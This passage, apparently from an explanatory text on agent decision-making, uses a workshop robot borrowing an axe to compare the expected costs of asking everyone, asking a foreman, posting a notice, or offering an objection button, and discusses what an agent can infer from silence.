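The burden grows with the number of people. Suppose that 20 people use the workshop and that each independently has a 1% chance of wanting the axe in the next hour. If the robot keeps it, their expected total loss is 2, so a robot that asks nobody hangs it up and loses 1.5. It has four alternatives:

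- **Ask everyone.** Each answer costs the person 0.1, and everyone tells the truth.
- **Ask a representative.** A foreman spends 0.1 on answering and knows the plans of 15 of the 20.
- **Post a notice.** It says that the robot will have the axe for an hour. Half the people see it, at a cost of 0.01 each. Those who see it and need the axe can plan around this and lose 5 instead of 10.
- **Offer a way to object.** The same notice has a button beside it that makes the robot return the axe. Pressing it costs 0.1, and everyone who sees the notice and needs the axe does so.

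| What the robot does | Expected total loss | Who may go without the axe |
|---|---|---|
| Asks nobody and hangs up the axe | 1.50 | Nobody |
| Asks everyone | 2.27 | Nobody |
| Asks a representative | 0.74 | The five people whose plans he doesn't know |
| Posts a notice and keeps the axe | 1.60 | Anyone who needs it |
| Posts a notice with a button | 1.16 | People who don't see the notice |

Asking everyone works worst, because the interruptions cause more trouble than the robot has in hanging up the axe. If the robot only gives notice, people learn its plans but it learns nothing about theirs. The button works better because only people with a reason to object need to do anything.

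The foreman does best here, but only because he knows so much. If he knew the plans of just five people, the agent would gain nothing by asking him. He may also know least about visitors and newcomers, who are the most likely to be bystanders. A representative can pass on other people's needs only if they have told him about them, and they may not have agreed to let him speak for them.

Both the foreman and the button lower the total loss by moving some of it from the robot to people it hasn't heard from. To avoid this, the robot could limit the risk to any one person, as with the limit on harsh probes. It should also be careful about what it infers from silence. If nobody presses the button, that is evidence only about people who saw the notice and could have reached the button, so the chance that anyone else wants the axe is still 1%.

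The same applies to someone who hears a question and doesn't answer. If the robot took her silence as a "no" and kept the axe, she would have to answer its questions just to keep access to a tool that was there before the robot arrived. The robot should protect her as it would have if it hadn't asked, by hanging up the axe unless it has other good evidence that she doesn't need it.
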